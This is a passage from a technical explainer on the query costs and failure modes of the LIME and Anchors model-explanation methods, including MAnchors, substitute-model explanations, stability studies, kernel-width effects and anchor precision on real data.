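If the first 1,000 copies give a p-value of 0.2, then $Z_p$ is 0.84 and S-LIME needs about 3,800 copies. If the p-value is 0.4, the two features are nearly tied and it needs about 42,000. It can keep the copies it already has and generate only the extra ones. If two features mattered equally, it would run forever, so Zhou and colleagues let users set a maximum number of copies.

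This means the number of model calls varies for LIME, as it does for Anchors, and LIME needs more calls when the choice between features is closer. The extra calls make the selection of features repeatable, but they can't improve a linear formula that fits the model badly, as in the "not bad" example.

### Why the cost of Anchors varies

Anchors has no fixed $N$, and three things determine how many calls an explanation takes.

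The number of model calls Anchors needs depends partly on how many candidate rules it compares, because each candidate needs at least a few samples of its own. For a text of 20 words, greedy search compares 20 rules at the first step and 19 at the second. A beam search that keeps ten rules also compares 20 at the first step, but 145 at the second, because it extends each of the ten one-word rules it kept.

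Longer rules need more model calls because each extra condition requires another round of comparisons. A prediction close to the boundary between two classes may need a rule with nine or more conditions, which takes many calls to find and is hard to read.

The number of calls Anchors needs often depends most on the gaps between the candidates' precisions. Suppose the bounds use $\beta=3$ and the tolerance is 0.1, as Ribeiro and colleagues set it. If one word has an estimated precision of 0.99 and the others are at 0.5, KL-LUCB, the procedure that samples the closest candidates, can pick the best word after about a dozen samples of each. For 20 words, that is roughly 240 calls. If five words are all tied at 0.5, it needs about 600 samples of each, or 3,000 calls, to establish that none is much better than the rest. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 would quadruple the total to about 12,000 calls.

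The tie in "This movie is not bad" is of this second kind. Greedy search would use about 3,000 calls to choose among five equally good words, even though the sentence has only 32 possible copies when each word is either kept or replaced by "UNK". With a beam width of ten, the search can keep all five words and doesn't have to choose among them. In a longer text, it would still have to choose if more than ten words tied.

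Yu and colleagues, who developed the faster method MAnchors, give this expression for the average cost of the original search:

$$O\bigl(k\cdot n\log n\cdot\log(n/\tau)\cdot T\bigr)$$

Here $k$ is the number of conditions in the final rule, $n$ the number of features in the input, $\tau$ the precision threshold and $T$ the time one model call takes. The total time is proportional to $k$. Going from 20 features to 40 roughly triples the time each step takes, because there are twice as many candidates and each comparison between them needs somewhat more model calls.

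The expression is useful for comparing inputs of different sizes, but it can't predict how many model calls a particular explanation will need, because it omits the gaps between precisions, the tolerance, the permitted chance of error and the beam width. Two texts of the same length with rules of the same length can therefore need very different numbers of calls.

### The price of confirming a rule

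After choosing a candidate, Anchors still has to establish that its precision exceeds the threshold. In the simplest form of the bound, the number of samples this takes is:

$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{d(p,\tau)}$$

Here $p$ is the rule's true precision, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error and $d(p,\tau)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two precisions. For $\delta=0.05$, the numerator is about 3. The table gives the results for $\tau=0.95$.

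| True precision | Divergence from 0.95 | Samples needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0513 | 59 | accept |
| 0.99 | 0.0247 | about 120 | accept |
| 0.98 | 0.0121 | about 250 | accept |
| 0.97 | 0.0049 | about 610 | accept |
| 0.96 | 0.0011 | about 2,700 | accept |
| 0.94 | 0.0010 | about 3,000 | reject |
| 0.90 | 0.0207 | about 150 | reject |
| 0.50 | 0.8304 | 4 | reject |

Judging a rule takes few model calls if its precision is far from the threshold of 0.95, but thousands if it is just above or below. If the precision is exactly 0.95, the sampling could continue indefinitely. This is a problem because the search adds one condition at a time and may test rules just below the threshold before it reaches one above it. For example, it may use 3,000 calls to reject a rule with a precision of 0.94 when adding one more condition would raise the precision to 0.99.

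By these simple bounds, an easy explanation might take about 240 calls to find a one-word rule among 20 words and 120 more to confirm that its precision of 0.99 is high enough. The real algorithm needs more, because its bounds contain further terms that grow with the number of candidates and rounds. Even with several times as many calls, it would still need fewer than LIME with 5,000 copies. It would need more than LIME if candidate words tied and the chosen rule's precision were 0.96.

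### Judging every rule at once

The search could avoid bad early choices by testing every possible rule. Lopardo and colleagues worked out how many samples this exhaustive version needs on text. If a text has $b$ words and each rule gets $n$ samples of its own, all the estimated precisions are within $t$ of the truth with a probability of more than:

$$1-2^{b+1}e^{-2nt^{2}}$$

So $n$ should be well above $b/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the share of copies that may change class, $1-\tau$. For 20 words and a threshold of 0.95, $b/\varepsilon^2$ is 8,000. The result that makes the choice of rule reliable requires estimates within a quarter of $\varepsilon$, or 0.0125. By the formula above, reaching this accuracy with 95% probability takes about 56,000 samples per rule.

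The number of samples per rule grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the number of possible rules doubles with every added word. A 20-word text has about a million rules, and testing them all at 56,000 samples each would take about 59 billion model calls. A practical search therefore has to skip most of the rules.

### Guarantees for short rules

Greedy search skips most of the possible rules, but it doesn't guarantee a short one. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, give the example of a model that depends on whether two features agree, as the invented model for "not bad" does. Two conditions are always enough for a precise rule, but greedy search may add every irrelevant feature before the two that matter. They also say that beam search fails on similar examples.

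Their algorithm is also greedy, but it adds the condition that makes the model least sensitive to random changes in the remaining features, rather than the one that raises precision most. Suppose each word in the "not bad" sentence switches between present and absent with probability 0.1. The prediction changes if exactly one of "not" and "bad" switches, which happens 18% of the time. Fixing "not" reduces this to 10%, while fixing "movie" leaves it at 18%. The sensitivity measure therefore identifies a relevant word at the first step, when all five candidates tie on precision.

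Blanc and colleagues proved that the number of model calls their algorithm makes grows polynomially with the number of features, the average length of the shortest exact rules, and the reciprocals of the permitted error and failure probability. Their bound on the rule's length does not depend on the number of features. The proof assumes that the features are binary and all combinations of their values are equally likely, and it guarantees success only on most inputs.

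The guarantee is also far too loose to predict how many calls the algorithm needs in practice. One step in the proof involves the factor $(1/(\varepsilon\delta))^9$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. If both are 0.05, that factor is $2.6\times10^{23}$. The theorem shows that short, precise rules don't inherently require an exponential number of calls, and the idea of measuring sensitivity may be useful on its own. The paper has no experiments comparing the algorithm with Anchors on real classifiers.

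Rules with no exceptions take more calls to find. In a follow-up, *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied rules that must hold for every possible input. They proved that, for an arbitrary model with $n$ features and rules of up to $k$ conditions, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $2^k+k\log n$ calls. One reason is that a model might change its output only when $k$ particular features take one particular combination of values. A random copy has that combination once in $2^k$ tries, which is about once in a million for 20 features. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 can ignore such a rare exception, so allowing a few errors saves a great many calls.

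Structure in the model can also reduce the number of calls. A model is monotone if switching a feature on can push its output in only one direction, as in a credit model where a higher income never hurts the applicant. A classic method by Dana Angluin finds an exact rule for such a model with one call per feature. It starts with all the features that favour the prediction and tries removing them one at a time, setting every feature outside the rule to its least favourable value. If the prediction stays the same, the removed feature was unnecessary. One call per feature is enough because no other combination of values outside the rule could be worse for the prediction.

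Blanc and colleagues developed an algorithm that needs on the order of $k^8\log n$ calls, which grows only logarithmically with the number of features. For a rule of five conditions, $k^8$ is about 390,000, so Angluin's simple method probably needs fewer calls unless the input has hundreds of thousands of features. Neither method applies to the "not bad" model, where adding "not" can push the prediction either way.

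### Reusing earlier rules

Anchors normally starts from an empty rule for every input, even if it has just explained a very similar one. MAnchors, which Yu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, stores partial results and adapts them. For a new input, it works as follows:

1. It searches its memory for the most similar input it has already explained.
2. If nothing is similar enough, it runs Anchors as usual. Along the way, it saves the first rule to reach a lower precision threshold, which the researchers set at 0.8.
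3. If it finds a match, it takes the saved rule and replaces each condition with the most similar feature of the new input. It then takes a few samples and removes any conditions that contribute little.
4. It continues the ordinary search from this adapted rule, adding conditions until the precision reaches 0.95.

Suppose the memory contains the rule "best" for "This is the best movie that I've ever seen", and the new input is "He was really nice today and helped me a lot". The new sentence doesn't contain "best", but "nice" plays a similar role, so the search can start from "nice". Saving the unfinished rules makes sense because they have fewer conditions and fit more inputs, while a complete rule would often contain details relevant only to the original sentence.

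Yu and colleagues compared the two methods on income records, film-review comments and photographs. The times are averages per explanation.

| Model and task | Anchors | MAnchors | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, income | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11 times | 54% |
| Neural network, income | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87 times | 51% |
| Boosted trees, income | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76 times | 46% |
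| Random forest, sentiment | 32.10 s | 18.92 s | 1.69 times | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B, sentiment | 513.06 s | 58.70 s | 8.74 times | 87% |
| YOLOv8, photographs | 61.34 s | 31.91 s | 1.92 times | 47% |

The gain is largest and matters most for Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Explaining 1,000 comments one after another, as SP-Anchor would require, would take almost six days with Anchors and about 16 hours with MAnchors. For the smaller models, the calls take up less of the total time, so avoiding them saves less. The photograph test also had only 200 images per category, and MAnchors needs up to about 100 inputs per category before its memory is well filled.

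With a second language model, Gemma-2-2B, the average time fell from 270 to 59 seconds on film reviews and from 259 to 89 seconds on news articles.

The rules get slightly worse. For Llama, average rule coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and the average rule grew from 4.34 conditions to 5.39. If the stored input isn't similar enough, the adapted rule contains conditions that the new input doesn't need, and the search must add others to reach the required precision. Yu and colleagues chose their settings for the greatest speed that kept the average change within 10% for coverage and 25% for length, so the Llama results are close to both limits. On film reviews with Gemma, coverage fell by almost a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13.

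All these experiments used $\delta=0.6$ for both methods. Yu and colleagues call this the default for Anchors, but the original paper used 0.05 and Seldon's text software uses 0.1. In the simple formula for confirming a rule, raising $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.6 cuts the number of samples almost sixfold. Ten matching samples in a row are then enough to accept a rule at a precision threshold of 0.95, compared with 59 before. A rule whose true precision is exactly 0.95 would pass the ten-sample test about 60% of the time.

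The comparison is still fair, since both methods had the same setting. But the times don't show how long either method would take at the original level of confidence. The relative saving could also differ, because at $\delta=0.05$ confirming the final rule takes more calls, and MAnchors still has to make them after skipping the early steps.

Reusing rules also makes an explanation depend on earlier inputs. The same comment may get one rule if it arrives first and another if the memory already holds a similar comment. To reproduce an explanation exactly, someone would have to save the memory along with the model.

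### Asking a cheaper model

Calls to commercial language models also cost money. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, calculated the cost of using LIME on OpenAI's GPT-4o. At 1,000 copies per explanation, explaining 50 examples takes 50,000 calls and costs more than $100. They considered a user who wants to shorten a long prompt by finding out which of its worked examples matter. For that user, the explanations could easily cost more than the shorter prompt would save.

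They run LIME on a small, cheap language model and use the result to explain the expensive one. This works only if the two models react similarly to altered copies of an input, so they check this in two ways. Before using the small model on a task, they explain up to 50 inputs with both models. They then measure how often each explanation's linear formula predicts the class that the expensive model gives to altered copies. The small model passes if a statistical test shows with 99% confidence that its explanations do at least 90% as well as those made with the expensive model.

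The second check applies to every new input and takes one call to each model. If their predictions differ, LIME explains the expensive model directly, using the full number of calls to it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with 12 language models. Almost all the small models that passed the first check were suitable, with an average precision of 98.9%. Overall, they report that the method kept more than 90% of the faithfulness of direct explanations at about 11% of the cost. With the small model running on local hardware, the cost of explaining GPT-4o with LIME fell to about 7% for judging the sentiment of sentences and 10% for generating short answers, but only to 18% for multiple-choice exam questions. The two models probably disagree more often on exam questions, so more direct explanations are needed.

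The small model's explanations were also useful for editing GPT-4o's prompts. In one test, the researchers used Kernel SHAP instead of LIME to rank the worked examples in the prompts, then removed the least important ones for as long as GPT-4o kept 90% of its performance. On chemistry questions, they could remove 41% of the examples using the small model's explanations, 49% using direct explanations, and 29% when removing examples at random. In a second test, they added harmful examples to a prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy on sentiment fell below 80%. When they used the small model's explanations to find and remove harmful examples, accuracy rose to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using direct explanations.

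Both tasks depend on properties of the prompt that most language models could probably detect. A substitute may miss a fault that is specific to one model. The newsgroups classifier relied on "Posting" because of an accident in its training data, and a substitute trained on other data would be unlikely to give that word any weight. Both models could still classify a message as being about atheism, so the explanation would pass the check on individual inputs. The check on the whole task might catch the difference if the fault affected many inputs, but it compares averages over at most 50 inputs, and a rare fault would hardly change them.

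Liu and colleagues expect small models to be poorer substitutes on tasks that need difficult reasoning. On such tasks, the check on individual inputs would send more explanations back to the expensive model, at 1,000 calls each.

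## When do LIME's weights mislead?

Computing LIME's weights with less computation helps only if the weights describe the model correctly. Researchers have tested whether they do, using models whose workings were already known, and have since found several conditions under which the weights are inaccurate.

### Tests with known answers

Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to at most ten words per prediction. They therefore knew which words mattered in each review. On average, LIME's ten-word explanations included more than 90% of those words, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

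The alternatives to LIME found fewer of the words that mattered. The greedy method, which removes words one at a time, did badly on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only in combination. The Parzen method approximates the whole classifier with a smooth function and uses that function's slope at the input. It missed many of the words, probably because such a function is hard to fit when there are thousands of words.

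This test counted only how many of the words the model used appeared in the explanation. If a model used six words, an explanation that listed those six and four irrelevant ones got a perfect score, whatever weights it gave them.

A second simulation did use the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly marked 25% of the features as untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features from the review changed it. A simulated user, who saw only LIME's explanation, subtracted the weights of the marked features and distrusted the prediction if that changed the surrogate's output. LIME had the highest average F1 score over 100 runs for all four kinds of black box on both sets of reviews. The other methods led the user to trust too few or too many predictions.

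The rules favoured LIME over some of the other methods. The greedy and random lists had no weights to subtract, so their users distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained a marked word. A random list of ten words has only about a 6% chance of containing no marked words. The comparison with Parzen was fairer, because its users could subtract weights too.

Later proofs also support LIME on simple models. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that if a model ignores a column of a table, LIME's weight for that column approaches zero as the number of copies grows. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME gives large weights to the words that decide the output of a small decision tree. If the model is linear, a word's weight is roughly its coefficient in the model multiplied by its TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. These proofs don't cover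 the step where LIME selects a few features.

### The same input, explained twice

LIME draws new random copies of the input on every run, so its weights differ from one run to the next. *Green LIME* (2025), a paper on choosing LIME's copies more efficiently, calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but only because the program then draws the same copies each time.

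Small errors matter most when two features are nearly tied. Suppose their true weights are 0.20 and 0.18, and random sampling gives each a typical error of 0.03. LIME would then rank them in the wrong order in about one run in three. Four times as many copies would halve the error, but the order would still be wrong about one time in six.

Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives closer copies more weight. Tan and colleagues found that, with narrow kernels, LIME was instead more stable when it weighted all copies equally. In their test on photographs with a kernel width of 0.25, the top-20 lists from two runs shared only about 11 patches on average, even with more than 2,000 copies per run. The LIME package's own distance formula should reduce this variation.

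In a test reported in *Inpainting Insights* (2026), LIME explained each of 100 images ten times, using the same patches each time. Agreement on the order of the ten strongest patches averaged 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings. That is high, but the strongest patches are also the easiest to rank consistently.

LIME did much worse on scanned documents when it divided the images in its default way. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 400,000 scans and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They divided the pages in several ways and compared the ranking of all the regions from one run to the next using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

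| How the page is divided | Rank correlation between runs | $R^2$ of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift patches (LIME's default) | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC patches (more compact) | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |

Stability seems to depend more on the number of regions than on whether they match the structure of a document, because LIME has to estimate a weight for every region from the same copies. Telnoff and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to that match, but the most stable division was a plain grid of 16 rectangles that ignores the text, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made them less stable than SLIC patches.

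In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) explained 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets 50 times each. They recorded how each feature's weight varied and counted how many top-ranked features had clearly separate weights. For a random forest, LIME matched or beat SHAP on none of the inputs in two datasets, and on 36% and 16% of inputs in the other two. It matched or beat DiCE, which looks for input changes that would alter the prediction, on 88 to 100% of inputs.

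This measure rewards consistency, so a method that always returned the same wrong ranking would get a perfect score. LIME can also score badly because two features really are about equally important.

Stability also depends on the model being explained. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores LIME's stability on business data with its own index. On a credit dataset, the score was 0.791 for a random forest but 0.636 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. LIME may therefore need more perturbed copies of the input to produce stable weights for some models than for others.

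The simplest remedy is to use more copies. Telnoff and colleagues raised the number from 100 to 8,000 and found that runs agreed more as it grew, with the fastest improvement when the page had few regions. S-LIME decides automatically how many copies to add. Averaging several runs has a similar effect. If the surrogate always uses the same features, averaging ten runs of 1,000 copies is almost the same as one run of 10,000, and both cut the random error to about a third of that in a single run of 1,000.

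BayesLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, reports a range of plausible values for each weight. If the ranges for two features overlap heavily, the order of their weights is unreliable. The ranges narrow as BayesLIME uses more perturbed copies of the input, even if a linear formula describes the model badly, so a narrow range doesn't mean the weight is a good explanation.

Another variant, DLIME, gives the same explanation every time because it replaces the random copies with a fixed group of similar examples from the training data. Tan and colleagues warn that these explanations may not describe the model well near the input. Knab and colleagues note similar trade-offs between stability, locality and computation in their survey. The version of GLIME that reaches the same final weights as LIME also has any fault present in those weights.

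### Settings that change the answer

Even with unlimited copies, the weights depend on the kernel width, which determines how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" in one document at different widths. It was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. A reader using the package's default width for text, 0.25, would therefore see "came" as evidence for the prediction, but at about 0.1 the same reader would see it as evidence against.

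Changing the width can also make LIME give zero weight to a feature the model uses. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a simplified version of LIME for tabular data. Their model took ten columns as input and computed $10x_1-10x_2$, so it used two columns equally strongly and ignored the rest. At a width of 1, LIME gave the two columns weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second weight was zero.

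Their later analysis showed that, under the package's default procedure, this can't happen with a linear model, because the width has no effect on the weights. The width can still matter for other models. For a non-linear model trained on wine data, one of LIME's weights changed sign as the width increased.

For linear models, the number of ranges into which LIME divides each column can cause the same problem. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the weight of column $j$ is equivalent to:

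$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\left(\mu_{\text{own}}-\bar\mu_{\text{others}}\right)$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the column's coefficient in the model, $\mu_{\text{own}}$ is the average value of the copies in the same range as the input, and $\bar\mu_{\text{others}}$ is the mean of the averages for the other ranges.

Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, its coefficient is 1, and the input has a value of 1. With four ranges, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input is in the third range, and the mean of the other three averages is −0.83, so the weight is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33. With five ranges, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input is in the middle range, whose average is 0, and the mean of the other four averages is also 0, so the weight is 0, although the model hasn't changed.

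Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a linear model with ten columns and an input near the centre of the data. With five ranges instead of four, all ten weights were close to zero in 100 runs. More copies wouldn't help, because zero is the correct result of the procedure.

The zero weight correctly indicates that a middling value neither raises nor lowers the prediction compared with a value from another range, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the model uses the column at all. The surrogate's $R^2$ also gives little warning of this. In the example above, if all copies count equally, the surrogate reproduces only about 6% of the variation even with four ranges.

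LIME can also give a column a large weight because of something the model does far from the input. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree-based model whose output was high in one small region and flat elsewhere. LIME gave one column a large weight for some inputs far from that region, because those inputs' values in that column fell in the same range as the region. LIME's distance counts the columns in which a sample and the input fall in different ranges, but ignores how far apart their values are. Garreau and von Luxburg expect the effect to be weaker in tables with many columns, where such alignments are less common.

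The way an image is divided into patches can hide what the model relies on. Many of the scans in Telnoff and colleagues' collection carry identification codes that reveal the type of document, and classifiers often use them as a shortcut. On 15 of the 60 pages the researchers examined, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC patches, the code was in the top five on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, probably because the patches merged the small code with its background.

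Text boxes are a good remedy for documents, but one measurement in their favour is less convincing. Telnoff and colleagues started from a masked page, restored the regions in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's confidence returned. The score was 0.764 for text boxes and 0.080 for Quickshift patches. When they added the rest of the page as one more region, the score for text boxes dropped to 0.179. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from leaving the background visible.

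There is no equally clear remedy for the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths for tabular data to avoid the widths at which weights vanish or change sign, but this makes the explanation less local. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an explanation, which would let readers see which settings produced the weights. A user can also repeat the explanation with several widths and different numbers of ranges, and rely only on conclusions that hold for all of them.

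One version of GLIME changes the neighbourhood by adding a small amount of random noise to the input instead of hiding patches. The user controls how far the noisy copies stray from the original. This version's surrogates fitted better than LIME's, whose $R^2$ was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. However, its weights describe how the model responds to slight noise, not to missing parts of the image.

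Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate LIME's and GLIME's explanations from 1 to 5. Ten people rated how well the explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition, and gave GLIME 3.37 and LIME 2.96. The difference was larger when another ten people rated how well the explanations accounted for the model's mistakes, with GLIME at 3.42 and LIME at 2.33. These ratings measure how convincing the explanations seemed, and people may find an explanation convincing even if the model works differently.

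### Copies that look like no real input

LIME fits its weights to a model's predictions on inputs that would rarely occur in practice. A typical copy of a photograph has half its patches hidden. Tan and colleagues treated each photograph as a vector and found that the distance between a copy and the original was about 0.7 times the length of the original vector. This is the expected ratio when half of an image is blacked out, since $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$. Copies of table rows can be just as unrealistic, because LIME draws each column's value separately.

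A model may behave differently on such inputs simply because it never saw anything like them in training. Someone can also exploit the difference deliberately, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated. Their attack combines a biased model $f$ with a harmless-looking model $g$ and a detector that recognises artificial inputs:

$$h(z)=\begin{cases}f(z)&\text{if } z \text{ looks like real data}\\ g(z)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

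Suppose a lender has a model $f$ that rejects applicants because of their race and a model $g$ that uses only their income. A detector sends real applications to $f$ and those it identifies as artificial to $g$. When an auditor runs LIME on a real applicant's decision, LIME submits thousands of altered copies of the application, and the detector sends most of them to $g$. LIME then attributes the decision to income. The surrogate's $R^2$ could still be high, because it measures the fit on the same altered copies.

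Slack and colleagues tried the attack on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and measured how often each feature appeared among the top three in the explanations. *SHLIME* (2025), a paper on defending against the attack, reproduces their results.

More realistic copies should be harder to detect. *Inpainting Insights* presents LILI, which fills hidden patches with generated content that matches the rest of the image. Its explanations were slightly less stable than LIME's but much more stable than those of LIME-G, an earlier method that also generates the missing content. Agreement between runs was 0.852 for LILI, 0.889 for LIME and 0.723 for LIME-G. The stability test did not involve a manipulated model, so it doesn't show whether realistic copies prevent the attack.

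Realistic filling can make LIME understate a region's importance. If LIME hides a dog's ear, a good image generator may draw another ear in its place. The classifier's output then barely changes, so the ear gets a small weight even if the classifier relies on ears. Grey patches remove the evidence more completely but make the image less natural.

An auditor can avoid artificial copies by comparing the model's decisions on real records. In the lending example, the auditor would find applicants with similar finances but different races and check whether the model treats them differently. The attack can't hide the bias from this test, because the model has to use $f$ on real applicants for the bias to have any effect. But the test requires enough similar applicants, and the auditor has to suspect race in advance.

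### Errors that reach submodular pick

SP-LIME builds its matrix from the absolute values of LIME's weights, so random errors in the weights don't cancel out. Suppose a model ignores a column, but sampling noise gives the column weights that vary around zero with a typical size of 0.01. Over 1,000 explanations, the signed weights would add up to only about 0.3 in either direction. The absolute values would add up to about 8, and SP-LIME takes the square root of that sum, which gives the column an importance of 2.8.

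A useless column can therefore look as important as one that strongly affects a few predictions. The problem is smaller for text, where each explanation lists only a few of the many possible words. Using more copies per explanation would reduce the problem. SP-LIME could also use BayesLIME's ranges to leave out weights that might well be zero.

SP-LIME ignores the signs of weights, so the weight of a word such as "came" can switch from negative to positive without affecting the selection, but a weight that falls to zero does affect it. For example, if a linear model uses age and LIME divides ages into five ranges, age may be missing from the explanations of middle-aged people. SP-LIME can then cover age only by choosing someone younger or older.

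Explaining more inputs does not correct an error that affects all of them in the same way. If the lender's model uses race in a way that LIME fails to detect, race has almost no weight in any row of the matrix. SP-LIME then gives race a low importance, so mentioning race does little to get an explanation chosen, even if the auditor runs LIME on every application the lender has received.

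## When does an anchor fail to hold?

Unlike LIME's weights, an anchor comes with a precision threshold, usually set so that the prediction should stay the same in at least 95% of the cases where the rule applies. How far a reader can rely on this figure depends on which cases are counted.

### Altered copies and real inputs

Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor's precision on altered copies of one input, but someone who wants to apply the rule to the next review or loan application needs to know how often it holds for real inputs. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines precision as a probability over the data, and this value can be far from the one measured on altered copies.

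With text, the released code replaces words with "UNK", so its copies contain only "UNK" and words from the original. Suppose a sentiment model treats "good" as positive unless "not" comes before it. For the review "The food is good", the rule "good" has a precision of 1 because no copy contains "not", but the rule fails on "The food is not good".

For tabular data, Anchors tests a rule on copies of the row being explained, in which the values outside the rule come from a random row. Suppose an insurer's model accepts retired people unless they are over 70, and 5% of all the people in the table are over 70. The rule "retired" then has a precision of 0.95 on the copies. If 60% of retired people are over 70, its precision on real applicants is only 0.4.

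The copies can also make a rule look less precise than it is on real data. If a model requires a person to be both a husband and male, and half the rows describe women, the rule "husband" has a precision of 0.5 on the copies, although it would hold for almost every real husband.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on tabular data by generating anchors from validation data and applying them to separate test data, using three datasets and three kinds of model. The average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and it fell below 95% in only two of the nine combinations, both on the rearrest data. This is good evidence that anchors for tables usually hold on real inputs. But an average of 95% could also arise if nine anchors in ten were always right and the tenth was right half the time. The test did not cover text or images.

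### Which words enter a text anchor

Lopardo and colleagues worked out which words an exhaustive version of Anchors selects for a linear text classifier. The classifier multiplies the coefficient $\lambda_j$ of word $j$ by the word's inverse document frequency $v_j$, which is high for words that few documents contain. It sums these products over all the words in the text, adds a constant $\lambda_0$, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero.

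Each word outside the rule has an even chance of staying in a copy. In a text with many different words, the totals for the copies therefore follow roughly a bell curve, and the precision of a rule $A$ is approximately:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\lambda_0+\frac12\sum_j\lambda_jv_j(m_j+a_j)}{\frac12\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2v_j^2(m_j-a_j)}}\right)$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $a_j$ is the number of those occurrences in the rule, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the average total and the denominator is its spread. Adding a word with a positive coefficient to the rule raises the average and reduces the spread, and the word with the largest $\lambda_jv_j$ helps most. Anchors therefore adds words in decreasing order of $\lambda_jv_j$ until the precision is high enough, and never needs a word that counts against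 the prediction.

A rare word can enter the rule before a common word with a larger coefficient, because words are ordered by their coefficient multiplied by their inverse document frequency. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, a word found in 500 has an inverse document frequency of 1.69, and a word found in nine has one of 5.61. If the common word is "good", with a coefficient of 2, its product is 3.4. If the rare word is "cosy", with a coefficient of 1, its product is 5.6, so "cosy" enters first. This order is faithful to the classifier, which does the same multiplication.

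Lopardo and colleagues compared this prediction with the output of the released code. They trained logistic models on three collections of reviews and measured the overlap between each anchor and the same number of top-ranked words, where 1 means identical sets. When the model gave the positive class a probability below 0.75, the average overlap was 0.82 for restaurant reviews, 0.80 for Yelp and 0.59 for IMDB film reviews. Over all positive predictions, the averages were 0.69, 0.35 and 0.32.

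The overlap is lower for confident predictions because they stay the same even after many words are removed. Many short rules therefore qualify as anchors, and the software chooses among them more or less at random. This makes a short anchor for a long, enthusiastic review a poor guide to which words influenced the model most. The pattern was similar for neural networks, using the gradient (how quickly the output changes with the word's input value) instead of the coefficient.

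An anchor can also leave out a second sufficient reason for a prediction. Lopardo and colleagues consider a model that predicts "positive" if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, they prove that the exhaustive version of Anchors returns only "good" because that rule is shorter.

The released code sometimes includes a word in the anchor even though the model ignores it, which the exhaustive version does not do. The researchers gave the word "indie" a coefficient of zero and explained the same review 100 times. Four of the ten most frequent anchors contained "indie", which they attribute to the approximate search.

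### How repetition removes a word from the rule

The rule can also omit a word that the model's prediction depends on. Lopardo and colleagues consider a model that predicts "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly consists of both words.

Suppose the review contains "very" $m$ times and "good" once. The rule "good" fails only on copies in which every "very" has been replaced, which happens with probability $1/2^m$.

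| Occurrences of "very" | Chance that a copy loses them all | Precision of the rule "good" | Anchor at a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 | "very" and "good" |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.750 | "very" and "good" |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.875 | "very" and "good" |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.938 | "very" and "good" |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.969 | "good" |

With a fifth "very" in the review, the chance of removing all of them drops below 0.05, so "good" qualifies as an anchor on its own, even though the model still requires both words. In 100 runs of the released code on reviews with four and five occurrences of "very", adding the fifth removed the word from most anchors.

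A rule can omit more than one needed word. For example, it can omit both a word that occurs five times and another that occurs six times, because a copy keeps at least one occurrence of each with probability $31/32\times63/64\approx0.954$.

The precision is correct here, but the rule is misleading. A reader would expect the model to rate any review containing "good" as positive, while it rates every review that has "good" without "very" as negative. LIME avoids this problem by default because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

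### Nine conditions for one prediction

Some anchors hold but apply to hardly anyone. Ribeiro and colleagues show one for a man whom a model gave a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. The table has twelve columns, and the anchor uses nine of them:

- He is between 28 and 37 years old.
- He is male.
- He is white.
- His country is the United States.
- He is married.
- His relationship is "husband".
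- He finished his education with high school.
- He has a blue-collar job.
- His capital loss is low.

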